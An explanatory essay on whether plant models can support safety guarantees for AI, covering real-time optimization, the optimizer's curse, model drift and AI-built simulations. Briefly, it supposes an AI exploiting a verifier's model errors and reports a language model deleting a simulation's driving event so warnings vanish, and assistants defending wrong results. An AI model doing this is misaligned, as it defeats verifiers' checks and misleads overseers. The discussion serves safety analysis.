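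The other argument is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because causing harm takes much less knowledge than ruling it out. Someone who wants the tank to overflow only needs to know that closing the outlet will do it, and can try something else if that fails, while proving that it will never overflow requires knowing every way it could happen. A capable AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can inspect or check.

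Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest complaint, in the same comment under Ammann's reply, is that advocates argue for feasibility and importance at different scopes. They discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that rigorous guarantees are needed. Hatfield-Dodds admits that different people often make the two arguments, but the gap is real. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, for instance by securing software, power grids and water supplies. That is plausible, but it is a smaller claim than a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system that deals with people all day.

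Hatfield-Dodds also calls the programme vaporware and asks for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the framework paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test it. ARIA has since dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems.

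## What happens when an optimizer acts on an imperfect plant model?

Real-time optimization (RTO), the software that searches for a plant's most profitable settings, is the closest thing in a plant to an AI system that chooses its actions with a world model. A model can predict a high profit because the settings are good or because the model is inaccurate at those settings, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

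### The RTO cycle

Commercial RTO systems almost all fit first and then optimize, which engineers call the two-step method. On the benzene column, one full cycle goes like this:

1. Detect a steady state. The model is a steady-state one, so the software first checks that the readings have settled. One common test divides the variance between successive readings by the variance of all the readings around their mean. Random noise around a constant level gives a ratio near 2. A slow drift gives a much lower one, because each reading then lies close to the one before.
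2. Fit the parameters. The software averages the last hour or so of data and finds the values of θ, such as the tray efficiency, that minimize Σ (measured − predicted)² / w², where w is the typical error of each instrument.
3. Optimize. With θ fixed, the software searches for the most profitable settings u within the operating limits.
4. Apply the settings. Model predictive control moves the column to the new targets. The software waits for the readings to settle and starts again, on a distillation unit usually no sooner than 30 minutes to two hours after the last run.

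A mistake early in the cycle carries through to the end. If the column is still warming up in step 1, the temporary build-up of heat makes the fitted tray efficiency wrong, and step 3 then finds the best settings for the incorrect model rather than for the real column.

### Three months at a Brazilian refinery

Published evaluations of working RTO systems are rare. Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, examined two commercial systems from different vendors, each on a crude oil distillation unit at a different Brazilian refinery. The performance figures cover 1,000 runs over three months from one of these systems, whose model had about 100,000 equations.

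The problems began with the definition of a steady state. The software let users set a tolerance, a minimum value for the variance between successive readings, and they had set it so high that it largely decided the result. Over 23 days, the original test classed eight flow and temperature signals as steady between 0% and 7% of the time. With the tolerance, it classed them as steady between 81% and more than 99% of the time. The original test was not clearly right either. Signal filters and frequent sampling make successive readings resemble each other, so the test wrongly indicates drift. But in one stretch of data, the software detected changes late and fitted its steady-state model while the unit's operating conditions were still changing.

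The fitting step converged in only 59.7% of the runs. It compared the model with 49 quantities, which included, besides measurements, parameters that engineers had tied to assumed values, a practice that biases the fit. Eleven parameters described the make-up of the crude oil. The crude changed about once a week, yet many of these parameters commonly jumped by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart, because of noise in the fit rather than drift in the plant. Engineers had limited the parameters to physically plausible values, and one of the eleven sat at its limit in 92% of the converged runs. Câmara and colleagues point out that such limits push the error into other parameters.

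Each run predicted the change in profit from moving the unit to the new settings. The predicted change was always positive, with a median of just 0.01%. A working optimizer can keep the current settings and never picks new ones with a lower predicted profit, so the positive predictions are not evidence of success. The researchers therefore also compared each run's profit forecast with the profit that the model calculated from new data at the start of the next run. The median difference was negative, so the calculated profit fell short of the forecast more often than not.

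Both profit figures come from the RTO model, as Câmara and colleagues stress, and would equal real profit only if the model were perfect. The study has no period with the optimizer switched off, so it cannot show whether the refinery made or lost money overall. Its results suggest that many of the moves were responses to noise. The researchers could not isolate the cause, since a wrong model structure, faulty instruments, false steady states and poor numerical convergence could all have contributed.

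### Why a good fit can lead to a bad decision

Better data would cure some of these problems, but a model can fit its data perfectly and still give bad advice. Suppose the only setting on the benzene column is the steam flow u, in tonnes per hour, and the true profit is

Φₚ(u) = 100 − (u − 10)²

The best steam flow is 10. The engineers' model leaves out the way liquid starts to back up on the trays at high vapour flow, so it puts the best steam flow at 12:

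Φ(u) = θ − (u − 12)²

The software can adjust θ, which raises or lowers the whole curve. The column starts at 8 tonnes, where the true profit is 96. The fit sets θ to 112, which reproduces the 96 exactly, and the model predicts a profit of 112 at 12 tonnes. The software moves the column there, past the true optimum, and the profit is 96 again. The next fit sets θ to 96, so the model exactly matches the plant's profit there. The model predicts that every other setting would earn less, so the software keeps the column at 12.

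Fitting θ makes the model's profit match the plant's at the current setting, but the decision depends on the slope of the profit curve. At 12 tonnes of steam, the model's slope is zero and the plant's is −4, so using less steam would earn more. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes the general case, in which the two-step method settles at a point where the slopes measured on the plant are not zero.

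The same thing happens with more realistic chemistry. Researchers often test RTO methods on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated plant with three reactions, and give the optimizer a model with only two. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, reports that the two-step method misses the optimum even when the smaller model matches the concentrations very well after fitting. In one version of the problem, from Pannocchia's lecture slides *Steady-state Real-Time Optimization*, the settings that are best according to the model earn 151.3, against 193.2 at the true optimum, a loss of 22%.

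### When a model is good enough to optimize with

Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, developed ways to check whether a model's optimum can coincide with the plant's. Under the definition that Forbes and Marlin proposed, a model is adequate if the RTO scheme can settle at the plant's true optimum, u*. For the two-step method, this means that the parameter values θ that the fit produces at u* must also satisfy

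∂Φ/∂u (u*, θ) = 0 and ∂²Φ/∂u² (u*, θ) < 0

The gradient condition requires the model's profit curve to be level at the plant's optimum. The curvature condition requires the curve to bend downwards there, so that the point is a peak and not a trough. With several settings, it must bend downwards in every direction the settings are free to move. The steam model fails the gradient condition because its slope at 10 tonnes is 4 for every value of θ.

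These conditions allow the model to be badly wrong about profit elsewhere, as long as it has no higher peak there. But nobody can check them without knowing the true optimum, which is what the optimizer is meant to find. Marchetti and colleagues call the conditions difficult both to achieve and to verify.

The optimum usually lies at operating limits, which makes the model's task easier in one respect. If there are as many active limits as settings, the limits determine every setting and curvature no longer matters. The model then only has to identify the right limits, and instruments can often show how close the plant is to each. However, model errors at a limit are a safety problem because they can push the plant past it. If the best settings lie at the pressure limit and the model underestimates pressure by 2%, the optimizer will run the column 2% over the limit. Marchetti and colleagues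 describe applying a model's optimum to a plant without further safeguards as "quite hazardous" for this sort of reason.

### Correcting the model with plant measurements

A method called modifier adaptation leaves the parameters alone and corrects the optimization problem. At the current settings uₖ, the software estimates the plant's slope from measurements and replaces the model's profit with

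Φₘ(u) = Φ(u) + s(u − uₖ), where s = ∂Φₚ/∂u (uₖ) − ∂Φ/∂u (uₖ)

Each operating limit G(u) ≤ 0 gets a similar slope correction t, and a shift b to match its measured level:

Gₘ(u) = G(u) + b + t(u − uₖ) ≤ 0, where b = Gₚ(uₖ) − G(uₖ)

In the steam example, the correction s is −4 at 12 tonnes. The corrected curve peaks where −2(u − 12) − 4 = 0, which gives 10 tonnes, the true optimum. At 10 tonnes the correction is still −4, so the column stays there.

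The corrections satisfy the gradient condition, so only the curvature condition remains. Any model whose profit curve bends downwards everywhere meets that condition, so even a crude model can work. Marchetti and colleagues report that all six variants of the method tested on the Williams-Otto reactor reached the plant's optimum.

The theory guarantees that any point where the method settles meets the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum, but not that the method will settle. If the model's curve is four times flatter, θ − 0.25(u − 12)², the corrected model moves the column from 12 tonnes to 4, then to 28, tripling its distance from the optimum each time. One defence is to take only a fraction of each calculated step. Another is to compare each result with the forecast. In the move to 4 tonnes, the corrected model predicts a gain of 16 and the plant loses 32, so the software would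 return to 12 and search closer to it next time. By then the column has already run at the bad setting. Here that costs money, but if the forecast had been about a pressure limit, the trial could have caused an accident.

*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (Bunin, François and Bonvin, 2013) proposed conditions under which any real-time optimization algorithm would reach the true optimum without breaking a safety-critical limit on the way. No general method guaranteed this at the time. According to Marchetti and colleagues, the conditions often make progress too slow because they rely on an upper bound on how fast each limit could change. This is the same trade-off as with the wider tank models.

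Measuring slopes is also slow. No instrument measures them directly, so the software has to change each setting a little, wait for the plant to settle and compare the results. With n settings, this takes at least n + 1 steady states, including the current one. If a column takes two hours to settle, measuring the slopes for ten settings takes 20 hours, and the software has to measure them again after the next move.

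The size of the trial step also matters. In the steam example, a step from 12 to 12.5 tonnes gives a slope of −4.5 instead of −4. A smaller step would reduce that error but magnify the effect of noise in the profit readings. If each reading can be off by 0.5, the slope over half a tonne can be off by 2, which shifts the next steam flow by a tonne.

To reduce the number of new trials, the software can use past moves as trials, or correct the model only in the directions that matter most. One team flying a power-generating kite used the second approach to reduce 40 inputs to two. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) combines the corrections with a statistical method for choosing trials. Still, most of the applications that Marchetti and colleagues list have fewer than five inputs, and only one was at industrial scale. Câmara and colleagues,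 writing the same year as Marchetti's group, found that industry hardly uses such methods because the trials disrupt production.

Modifier adaptation works because the software takes new measurements at each new operating point. A verifier that must approve an action before anyone tries it has no such measurements, so it depends much more on the model being right.

### How choosing the best option inflates its forecast

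An optimizer tends to choose settings whose profit the model overestimates, even when the model has no systematic error. Suppose an engineer compares ten settings that would all earn the same profit, using a model whose prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The engineer picks the setting with the highest prediction. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54σ, so if σ is $1,000 a day, the model overestimates the chosen setting's profit by about $1,540 a day on average.

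Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens in general, and the proof is short. Let V be the predicted value of an option and μ its true value. The chosen option has a prediction at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Therefore

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side, the amount by which the forecast exceeds the truth, must therefore average zero or more.

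The bias grows with the number of options, but slowly:

| Equally good options | Average excess of the best-looking forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, and published the corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). At a distance of σ, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the forecast for the chosen option is too high by 0.54σ on average, more than twice the 0.22σ in the original article. At 3σ, the figures are 98% and 0.07σ.

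An RTO system near its optimum is close to the worst case, because a profit curve is flat at the top and neighbouring settings earn almost the same. But neighbouring settings also share most of their errors, which reduces the bias. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two equal options whose errors always match produce no bias. A thousand steam flows between 10 and 12 tonnes are therefore not a thousand independent options. Selection could explain why results at the Brazilian refinery usually fell short of the forecasts, but so could the other faults there.

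Smith and Winkler propose correcting the bias by moving each prediction towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. If the true values of such settings have a standard deviation equal to σ, the correction halves each setting's predicted advantage over the average. This removes the bias if the assumed spread is right. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the analyst would get the probabilities this requires.

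### The same problem in learned world models

An AI system that plans with a learned world model repeats this kind of choice over many steps. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a model's transition probabilities can reverse its ranking of two actions. In the paper's example, the agent earns a reward if it reaches a good state. Action A reaches it with probability 1/2. Action B reaches it with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model puts that probability at 1/2 + ε/2. A planner that trusts the model picks B, the worse action, however small the error ε is.

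That choice loses only cε/2, so the theorem alone is not alarming. A nearly perfect model confuses nearly equal actions, and the mistake is cheap. Larger losses can arise when errors accumulate over a long plan. For a plan of H steps with a known reward of at most R per step, Zhu and colleagues bound the error in a policy's predicted total by

½ H(H − 1)Rε

With H = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 4.95 out of a possible 100. One policy's predicted advantage over another must exceed twice that, or 9.9, for the bound to establish that the advantage is real. With ε = 0.01, the required advantage is 99, so almost no comparison could meet that threshold.

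They also give an example of the opposite case, where a model is wrong about every transition but still gives the correct value for every policy, because all its errors concern something that does not affect the reward. As the steam example showed for fitted models, overall accuracy does not determine whether a particular decision is sound.

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a rule that accepts a change only when its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model error relevant to that decision, plus an allowance for estimation error. In small artificial worlds, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.1% to 0.3% over 11,520 requests. They also tried a calibrated version of it on language-model agents that call software tools. An agent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63% success on its own, 51% when it always followed the world model, and 92% under the rule. The fall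 to 51% came from one of three benchmarks. On the other two, the world model helped even without the rule. A world model can evidently help with one kind of task and do harm on another, which can't be seen from the average success rate.

### What changes with a wider search

An RTO system adjusts a limited number of settings within ranges that engineers chose, and it exploits a model error only by accident, when the error makes some setting look profitable. An advanced AI system could search much more widely, over long sequences of actions and kinds of action that are missing from the data used to build the model.

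A wide search is dangerous mainly because it reaches settings with little data, where the model's errors are probably larger. The number of options matters less. Going from ten options to a million only about triples the bias in the table, which assumes that errors are the same size everywhere. Suppose instead that ten familiar settings and one unfamiliar one are all equally good, but the forecast errors have a standard deviation of σ for the familiar settings and 10σ for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar setting then gets the highest forecast about 44% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if all the errors were the same size. When it does, its forecast is too high by about 9σ on average.

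A capable AI system might also learn where the verifier's model is wrong, perhaps from the proposals it rejects, and look for actions that exploit the errors. The errors would then no longer be random with respect to the choice, so a figure such as 1.54σ would not apply. The RTO record contains nothing like this, so it probably understates the problem for such a system. Developers could also use this ability before deployment by having AI systems look for places where the model and the plant disagree, then checking those places by experiment.

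### When checking a fixed policy avoids the problem

Selection bias arises when developers use the same predictions to choose a policy and to judge it. If they instead freeze a controller and then test it on new data from the plant, there is only one candidate, so they can't select for lucky errors. The result is then unbiased as long as the test itself is.

A model also needs to be accurate over a smaller range when the policy is fixed. Zhu and colleagues show that the error in a policy's predicted return depends on the model's errors in the states and actions that the policy reaches. A controller that always keeps the steam between 9 and 11 tonnes doesn't need an accurate model of the column at 20 tonnes, but a planner that is free to choose any policy does, because it may choose one that uses that much steam.

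Even when the controller is frozen, the verifier needs evidence from the plant, or at least from a model whose errors differ from those of the model the developers optimized against. "Keep the steam at 12 tonnes" is a fixed policy, and it will still score best on the model used to choose it. The bias also returns if developers keep submitting candidates until one passes. If a test passes an unsafe controller 1% of the time, and developers submit 100 of them with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A controller that keeps learning after the test needs a new test, because its policy has changed.

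A proof based on a true over-approximation avoids selection bias, because any controller that passes is safe, however many candidates the developers tried. Zhu and colleagues offer a statistical version, a certificate that bounds the model's error for every combination of state and action at once. It stays valid even when an AI system chooses its proposals after seeing the results. In their experiments, one certificate covered 200 such proposals with 664 queries to the real environment, instead of 350,400, and kept the risk of any false approval below 5%. Those environments had only 16 states and four actions. A distillation column has continuously varying temperatures, flows and compositions, and its owner cannot sample every combination, especially those close to an accident.

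## How fast do plant models drift, and what does it cost to keep them accurate?

A proof about the benzene column applies to the column as it was when engineers last matched the model to it. A year later the tubes are dirtier, the feed comes from another supplier and somebody has replaced a valve. Such changes increase the mismatch between the plant and the model. This growing mismatch, called drift, limits how long a certificate stays useful, and engineers have to keep correcting it for as long as the plant runs.

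### Why plants move away from their models

Machinery, unlike software, changes even when nobody modifies it. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, list wear, maintenance and user error among the causes of change in a physical system after it goes into service. In heat exchangers, a familiar cause is fouling, the build-up of dirt on the tubes.

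The reboiler of the benzene column, which delivers heat at the rate U × A × ΔT, shows how this spoils a model. Suppose that the heat transfer coefficient U is 1,000 W/m²K when the tubes are clean, the tube area A is 100 m² and the temperature difference ΔT between steam and liquid is 30 °C, so the reboiler delivers 3.0 MW. Dirt adds a resistance R:

1/U = 1/1,000 + R

If R grows by 0.00005 a month, a model that keeps U at 1,000 goes wrong like this:

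| Months since cleaning | True U (W/m²K) | Heat delivered at 30 °C | Model overstates heat by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.00 MW | 0% |
| 1 | 952 | 2.86 MW | 5% |
| 3 | 870 | 2.61 MW | 15% |
| 6 | 769 | 2.31 MW | 30% |
| 12 | 625 | 1.88 MW | 60% |

The operators notice that the reboiler is delivering less heat and raise the steam temperature. After 12 months they need a ΔT of 48 °C to get 3.0 MW. Then a maintenance crew cleans the tubes. If the column restarts at the steam temperature used just before the cleaning, the reboiler delivers 4.8 MW and boils off about 60% more vapour than intended. A model refitted to the dirty tubes would fail to predict this, while one that still used the clean-tube heat-transfer coefficient of 1,000 would predict it correctly.

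Other causes of drift work on different timescales. A catalyst loses activity over months or years, so the reactor upstream gradually sends the column a different mixture. Feed can change much faster, as at the Brazilian refinery, where the crude oil changes weekly. Owners also rebuild their plants. Marcos Núñez's doctoral thesis on a viscose-fibre plant in Austria, *Advanced Decision Support Through Real-Time Optimization in the Process Industry*, describes such upgrades as quite common.

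Instruments drift too, and the effect can look like a change in the plant. If the steam thermometer starts to read 2 °C high, an engineer who fits U to the clean reboiler gets 938 instead of 1,000, which looks like about 40 days of fouling. The heat balance alone cannot show which explanation is right. The same problem arises when a soft sensor disagrees with an analyser. Kano and Ogawa note in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* that engineers usually blame the soft sensor, though a blocked sampling line may have made the analyser wrong.

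### What companies report

Kano and Ogawa published the results of a 2009 survey of Japanese companies that covered 305 MPC applications and 439 soft sensors. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, puts the number of companies behind the soft-sensor count at 15. Their engineers named these problems with soft sensors:

| Problem | Share of answers |
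|---|---|
| Accuracy lost as the process itself changes | 29% |
| Work of collecting data | 22% |
| Work of building the model | 14% |
| Work of preparing the data | 7% |
| Accuracy poor since installation | 7% |
| Accuracy lost when operating conditions change | 7% |
| Difficulty of judging reliability | 7% |
| Cost hard to justify | 7% |

These percentages are shares of answers, so the 29% does not mean that 29% of the soft sensors had gone wrong. The survey measured what bothers engineers, which helps estimate where the effort goes but not how fast the models drift.

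Also, 386 of the 439 soft sensors in the sample used one of two linear statistical methods, and only 25 were physical models. The mass balance in a physical model keeps its form as the plant ages, and only the fitted parameters go out of date. A statistical model has no such fixed part, so this survey may overstate how much a good physical model would drift.

Kano and Ogawa credit MPC with outstanding robustness and report stable operation even when model parameters are wrong by about 50%. Yet low robustness against model error was the most common general complaint in their survey, with 26% of the answers. Fresh measurements can keep the controller stable, but a bad model may still make it slow or force operators to keep the column further from its limits than they would like. A safety proof has less room for error because it relies on the predicted values themselves. Of the answers about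 what theory should provide, 24% were requests for a clearer relation between model accuracy and control performance, so many of these engineers evidently did not know how accurate their models needed to be.

Operators can switch off a controller that works badly. Kano and Ogawa cite studies from 1993 and 2001 in which an average of about 70% of basic controllers ran in automatic mode. These controllers contain no plant model, but their settings assume that the plant responds in a certain way. At one Mitsubishi Chemical plant, 90% of the 190 controllers stayed in automatic over 30 days, even though operators had loosened the settings so much that disturbances easily upset the process. Engineers found 112 controllers worth retuning, finished the work in 12 days, and reduced the fluctuation of the controlled quantities by an average of 37%. Mitsui Chemicals checked more than 5,000 controllers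 and retuned over 250 that performed poorly. None of these figures separates drift from settings that were poor to begin with.

Later reports from Japan describe much the same problems. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) again lists process changes among the main practical issues, and says that maintenance-free soft sensors would need further research. In *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* (2023), Kano has the impression that surprisingly few factories use soft sensors freely. He mentions shortages of people and money and an overly conservative culture, as well as technical difficulties.

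### What the upkeep consists of

Skilled people are the scarcest resource for keeping plant models accurate. In the early 1990s Mitsubishi Chemical trained 15 process control engineers to install model predictive control (MPC) on 15 production units at five sites. According to Kano and Ogawa, these projects improved energy use and production capacity by 3% to 5% on average. By 2009 the company's control engineers had shifted towards working on smaller plants and maintaining existing systems. In the survey, 44% of the answers about MPC maintenance concerned passing on engineering know-how, and 33% concerned what to do when performance deteriorates. The 44% figure may be unusually high because many experienced staff were close to retirement at the time.

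The people who maintain one model also have to keep it consistent with others. *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation* (Galan, De Prada and colleagues, 2021) describes work on a Spanish refinery's hydrogen network, which links 18 plants. It reports that different departments often maintain the RTO and MPC models, which then disagree. In the reboiler, an RTO model with U refitted to 769 might pass its targets to an MPC model that still assumes clean tubes. The MPC would raise ΔT by 5 °C to gain 500 kW but get only 385 kW. Feedback would correct the shortfall, but the two models would not support the same proof.

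Plant tests take time and disturb production. Kano and Ogawa report that the test moves for fitting one MPC model sometimes take two weeks. The largest application they describe, at an olefins plant, adjusts 283 variables and controls 603.

Measurements also limit how fast anyone can detect drift. At the Showa Denko ethylene plant in Oita, a laboratory usually analysed the aromatics in one product stream once a day, so engineers could usually check a model of that stream directly only once a day. Automatic diagnosis helps, but people still have to investigate its alarms. Software at Sumitomo Chemical examined 118 control loops and diagnosed faulty valves in 12, and four of those valves had developed trouble.

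Buying control software is easier than keeping it tuned. Vendors supplied 94% of the MPC applications in the survey, but the buyer's staff still have to maintain the models. *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance and Maintenance and Improvement*, a petrochemical operator's paper, reports that commercial packages brought profits much sooner, but it also describes daily maintenance to keep performance high.

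Owners evidently found MPC worth this effort. Japanese companies reported 75 applications in 1990, 197 in 1995 (43 of them not yet finished) and 305 in 2009. The effort is harder to justify for RTO. Marcos Núñez gives the work of developing and maintaining models as one reason RTO is not more widespread, and adds that very large models are much harder to keep up to date.

### How often to update a model

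Frequent updates can reduce drift, but they also let measurement noise into the model. Suppose engineers estimate the reboiler's U once a day, with a typical error of 50 W/m²K, or 5%. Averaging the last n estimates cuts the noise to 50/√n W/m²K. But the average reflects U as it was about (n − 1)/2 days ago, and in the first month U falls by about 1.7 W/m²K a day.

| Days averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Typical total error |
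|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| 14 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| 30 | 9 | 24 | 26 |
| 90 | 5 | 74 | 74 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. An average over about two weeks works best here and gets within 2% of the true value. But if a crew cleans the tubes after six months, when U has fallen to 769, the next day's 14-day average contains 13 readings from before the cleaning and only one from after. It puts U at about 785, when the true figure is 1,000. An engineer who knows about the cleaning can discard the old readings, but a program that has only the measurements may take days to correct its estimate.

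Kim describes this as a general weakness of methods that give more weight to recent data. They can follow gradual changes but not abrupt ones, such as a new catalyst or a cleaning. At the Oita plant, for example, researchers compared a soft sensor's estimates for aromatics with laboratory results over 300 days in 2007. Although the sensor was updated with each day's result, its estimates were biased from around day 100, when the plant changed the pressure of a compressor.

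The researchers then tried a different method, which builds a small new model for each estimate, using past data in which the variables were related in a similar way. Kano and Ogawa report that this reduced the typical error from 1.33 to 0.90. The method needs a record of similar conditions, so it would help less with a change the plant had never been through.

Frequent updating has another drawback, which matters more for safety. Kano and Ogawa warn that if a plant runs within a narrow range for a while, a model that keeps learning adapts too closely to that range and no longer works well outside it. An update can therefore improve the next day's forecast but make the model less accurate at the pressure limit.

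Researchers have recently worked on checking models continuously instead of on a fixed schedule. Mertens and Denil reuse the measures that engineers apply when they first validate a model, such as the root mean square error between simulation and measurement. Their method calculates these measures from operating data to detect when the system has changed, then re-estimates the model's parameters from past data. They demonstrate it on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports. They assume that nobody can run experiments on a crane while it is in use, so they compare the model only with the crane's normal operation.

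*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that determines when to update the twin, a neural network that supplies forecasts to a model predictive controller. For each new measurement, the software calculates which way it would have to adjust the network to reduce the error. While the network is accurate, these adjustments point in different directions and roughly cancel out. If they start to point consistently one way, the process has probably changed, and the software updates the twin by training a small set of added parameters. It leaves the original network unchanged, which reduces the risk of fitting noise or losing what the network had already learned.

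Before the new version goes into service, it has to outperform the old one in a statistical test. The software compares both versions' errors on the same data and repeats the comparison on many resampled blocks of consecutive measurements. It uses blocks because neighbouring errors tend to be alike, and treating them as independent would make a chance result look more convincing than it is.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a mathematical system with abrupt changes and on a simulated metal 3D printer whose material properties changed gradually. Predictions improved in the periods they evaluated after each update. In the printer simulation, the controller also followed its target more closely and broke fewer constraints than with the other methods they compared. These results are encouraging, but the researchers introduced the drift themselves, into simulations they could observe fully. A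 real plant also has faulty gauges and unrecorded repairs. A safety proof needs a model that allows for everything the plant could do, and a lower average error does not show that the updated model meets this requirement.

### What an update does to a certificate

When engineers update the model, the old certificate remains valid only if the new version allows no behaviour that the old one ruled out. Narrowing a range therefore keeps the certificate valid. But if the certificate covers values of U from 900 to 1,000 and the update moves the range to 850 to 950, the proof does not cover the values below 900.

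One way to avoid repeated proofs is to certify the whole range in advance. Suppose the column can safely take at most 3.0 MW of heat. A certificate for the full year must cover any U between 625 and 1,000, so ΔT can't exceed 30 °C, the limit for clean tubes. By the end of the year, the dirty reboiler delivers only 1.88 MW, more than a third below the safe maximum. If the certificate is renewed monthly, each range is much narrower and the shortfall never exceeds 5%. But the estimate of U is also uncertain, and if it can be off by 3% either way, the largest shortfall with monthly certificates rises to about 10%.

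The narrow range makes cleaning a problem again. In the twelfth month the certificate would allow a ΔT of about 46 °C, which is dangerous with clean tubes. The certificate therefore has to end when the crew cleans the reboiler, even if it hasn't expired yet, and somebody has to tell the verifier about the cleaning.

Repeating the proof each month may be quick because a computer can do it, but gathering evidence that U lies in the new range takes longer. If every monthly update needed a two-week plant test, the plant would spend 24 weeks of the year on tests. Ordinary operating data are far easier to collect, but they mostly cover ordinary operation. Mertens and Denil cite a standard definition under which a model is valid for a particular purpose and range of conditions, and any use beyond those needs new validation. Refitting a model for economic control therefore does not by itself make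 it valid for a proof about the pressure limit.

Some drift becomes predictable once the model includes it. Marcos Núñez added the state of fouling to models of the Austrian plant's evaporators and cooling systems and fitted the relations to plant data. Tests of the resulting optimizers on historical data suggested significant savings and showed that the plant's existing rule for choosing which unit to clean was not the cheapest. A verifier could use such a model to issue a single certificate whose limit on ΔT rises each month as the tubes get dirtier. That proof would depend on the fouling forecast, which measurements would have to keep confirming.

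Nobody seems to have settled how certificates should work for a twin that keeps changing. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review from the same group at Northwestern University, lists assurance and certification over a twin's whole life among the challenges for future research.

### Whether AI will make accurate models cheap

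Much of this work is skilled labour, which AI systems now do a good deal of. If agents can write and repair plant models in minutes, upkeep might stop being an obstacle. Kano's 2023 article opens with an imagined reader who says that anyone with data can quickly build a soft sensor, or let AI do it. Kano replies that this sometimes works but is often difficult. Kano wrote this before the agents of 2026, and several groups have since tested what those agents can do.

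*CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to plant practice. Its system divides the work of building a process simulation among seven AI roles, such as reading the flow diagram, connecting the units and setting the operating values. Fixed programs check the result at each stage. On 82 requests held out of training, the system produced a working simulation 75 times, or 91.5%. Three general-purpose models in the same workflow succeeded between 28% and 55% of the time. Almost every case needed at least one round of debugging, and without debugging the success rate fell to 18%. The general-purpose models tested were not the strongest of late 2026, so the rates for such models have probably risen.

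Success here means only that the model passes the checks and the solver finds an answer. The model may not match a plant, or even the reference model. The connections between units agreed with the reference at an average score of 0.78 out of 1. If all 75 working simulations had matched it, the average would have been at least 0.91, so some of them solved with different connections. A different layout is not always wrong, but finding an answer does not show whether the layout is right.

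In one of the researchers' examples, an agent modeled a process that makes benzene from toluene. It set the reactor to convert 75% of the toluene and purged 20% of the recycled gas, and the model solved on the first attempt. Those assumptions are reasonable for a design study, but in an existing plant somebody has to measure the reactor's actual conversion.

Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, show how convincing a wrong model can be. In April and May 2026, a researcher with no experience of the software or the process used GPT and Claude models to simulate a reactor that grows graphene from methane. A single request for the whole simulation never produced one that converged. Building it in six stages worked, but several of the results were wrong in ways that looked right:

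- Both assistants used a transport equation that ignores changes in gas density. In the simulation, about 73% of the methane disappeared, which looked just like a chemical reaction at the surface.
- Errors in the surface chemistry made the graphene cover the copper about 200 times too fast. Through three revisions, the assistant defended the wrong results with plausible physical arguments.
- An inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s, when the correct figure was 3.45, survived 13 further prompts before anyone noticed.

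Chiang and He caught such errors with checks they had fixed in advance. For example, methane should not run out anywhere when the reaction is switched off. Checks like this need no plant data, and an AI agent could run thousands of them. They can expose bad physics but not a wrong reaction rate. The researchers took the rates in this simulation from the literature and had not calibrated them by experiment. This was also a single case study, and the person in charge lacked the expertise to spot the errors.

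Stricter procedures help. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had a language model prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Documentation and worked examples raised the number of correctly structured inputs from 5 to 20 out of 20. But all 20 simulations met the full acceptance criteria only when fixed rules prepared the whole input. During development, the model once "repaired" an input by deleting the event that drove the calculation, so the warnings disappeared and the simulator stopped without taking any time steps. Later versions allowed only small, local repairs, which fixed three faults the researchers had planted. Even so, some simulations in their supporting tests passed the physics checks but differed from what the user had asked for.

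Repairing a model may be harder than building one, at least with some methods. *Hype Meets Reality* (2026) tested three language models, including GPT-5.5, on 19 faulty models in Simulink, a common program for designing control systems. The language models proposed changes, and a search procedure tried them out. Each language model led to valid repairs for 4 of the 19, while FlowRepair, an existing search-based tool, repaired 16. An agent that could investigate the fault itself, rather than only propose changes, might do better.

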